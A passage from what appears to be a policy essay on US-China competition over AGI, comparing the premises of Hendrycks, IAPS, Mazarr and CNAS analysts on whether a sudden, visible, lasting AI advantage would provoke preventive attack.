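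Stokes describes four phases of competition: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. He warns that governments may not be able to tell these phases apart. He wants the United States to track important inputs and performance thresholds, and to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. In much of the writing on MAIM, China attacks an American project, but Stokes's recommendations show that American planners might consider attacking a Chinese one if they were behind.

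He also recommends regular talks with China. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could let one side explain an alarming event before the other acted on it, though neither side could use it to prove that it wasn't close to a breakthrough.

### The premises behind the disagreement

| Source | How sudden is the advantage? | Can rivals see it coming? | Would it last? | Do leaders believe in it? |
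|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | It could grow very quickly | Yes, soon enough to act | It could become a monopoly | They will see a threat to survival |
| IAPS (Delaney) | Probably months to years | Probably | Only if the gap stays large | China probably would |
| Mazarr | Gradual and uneven | Poorly, with no clear threshold | No total advantage is likely | Not at present |
| CNAS (Stokes) | Perhaps with no distinct starting point | Perhaps not | Both states might eventually have AGI | AGI is not yet the central goal in China |

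The case for expecting an attack depends on all four premises being true. Rivals can't act to prevent a lasting advantage that they don't see coming, and they may not think it worth going to war over one that would last only a few months. If each premise independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. The premises probably aren't independent, though. For example, a sudden jump in AI would be harder to see coming but easier to turn into a lasting lead.

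Mazarr's gradualism seems the better assumption for factories, medicine and armed forces, where new ideas need years of testing and construction, but it is a less safe assumption for software. If AI research accelerated sharply, a large gap in ability could open before either economy had changed much, and rivals would have to decide how to respond while there was still little physical evidence of it.

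Beliefs could change faster than the other conditions. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and Stokes finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley. But Stokes also sees AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing. If American politicians and companies keep saying that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, Chinese leaders may come to believe them.
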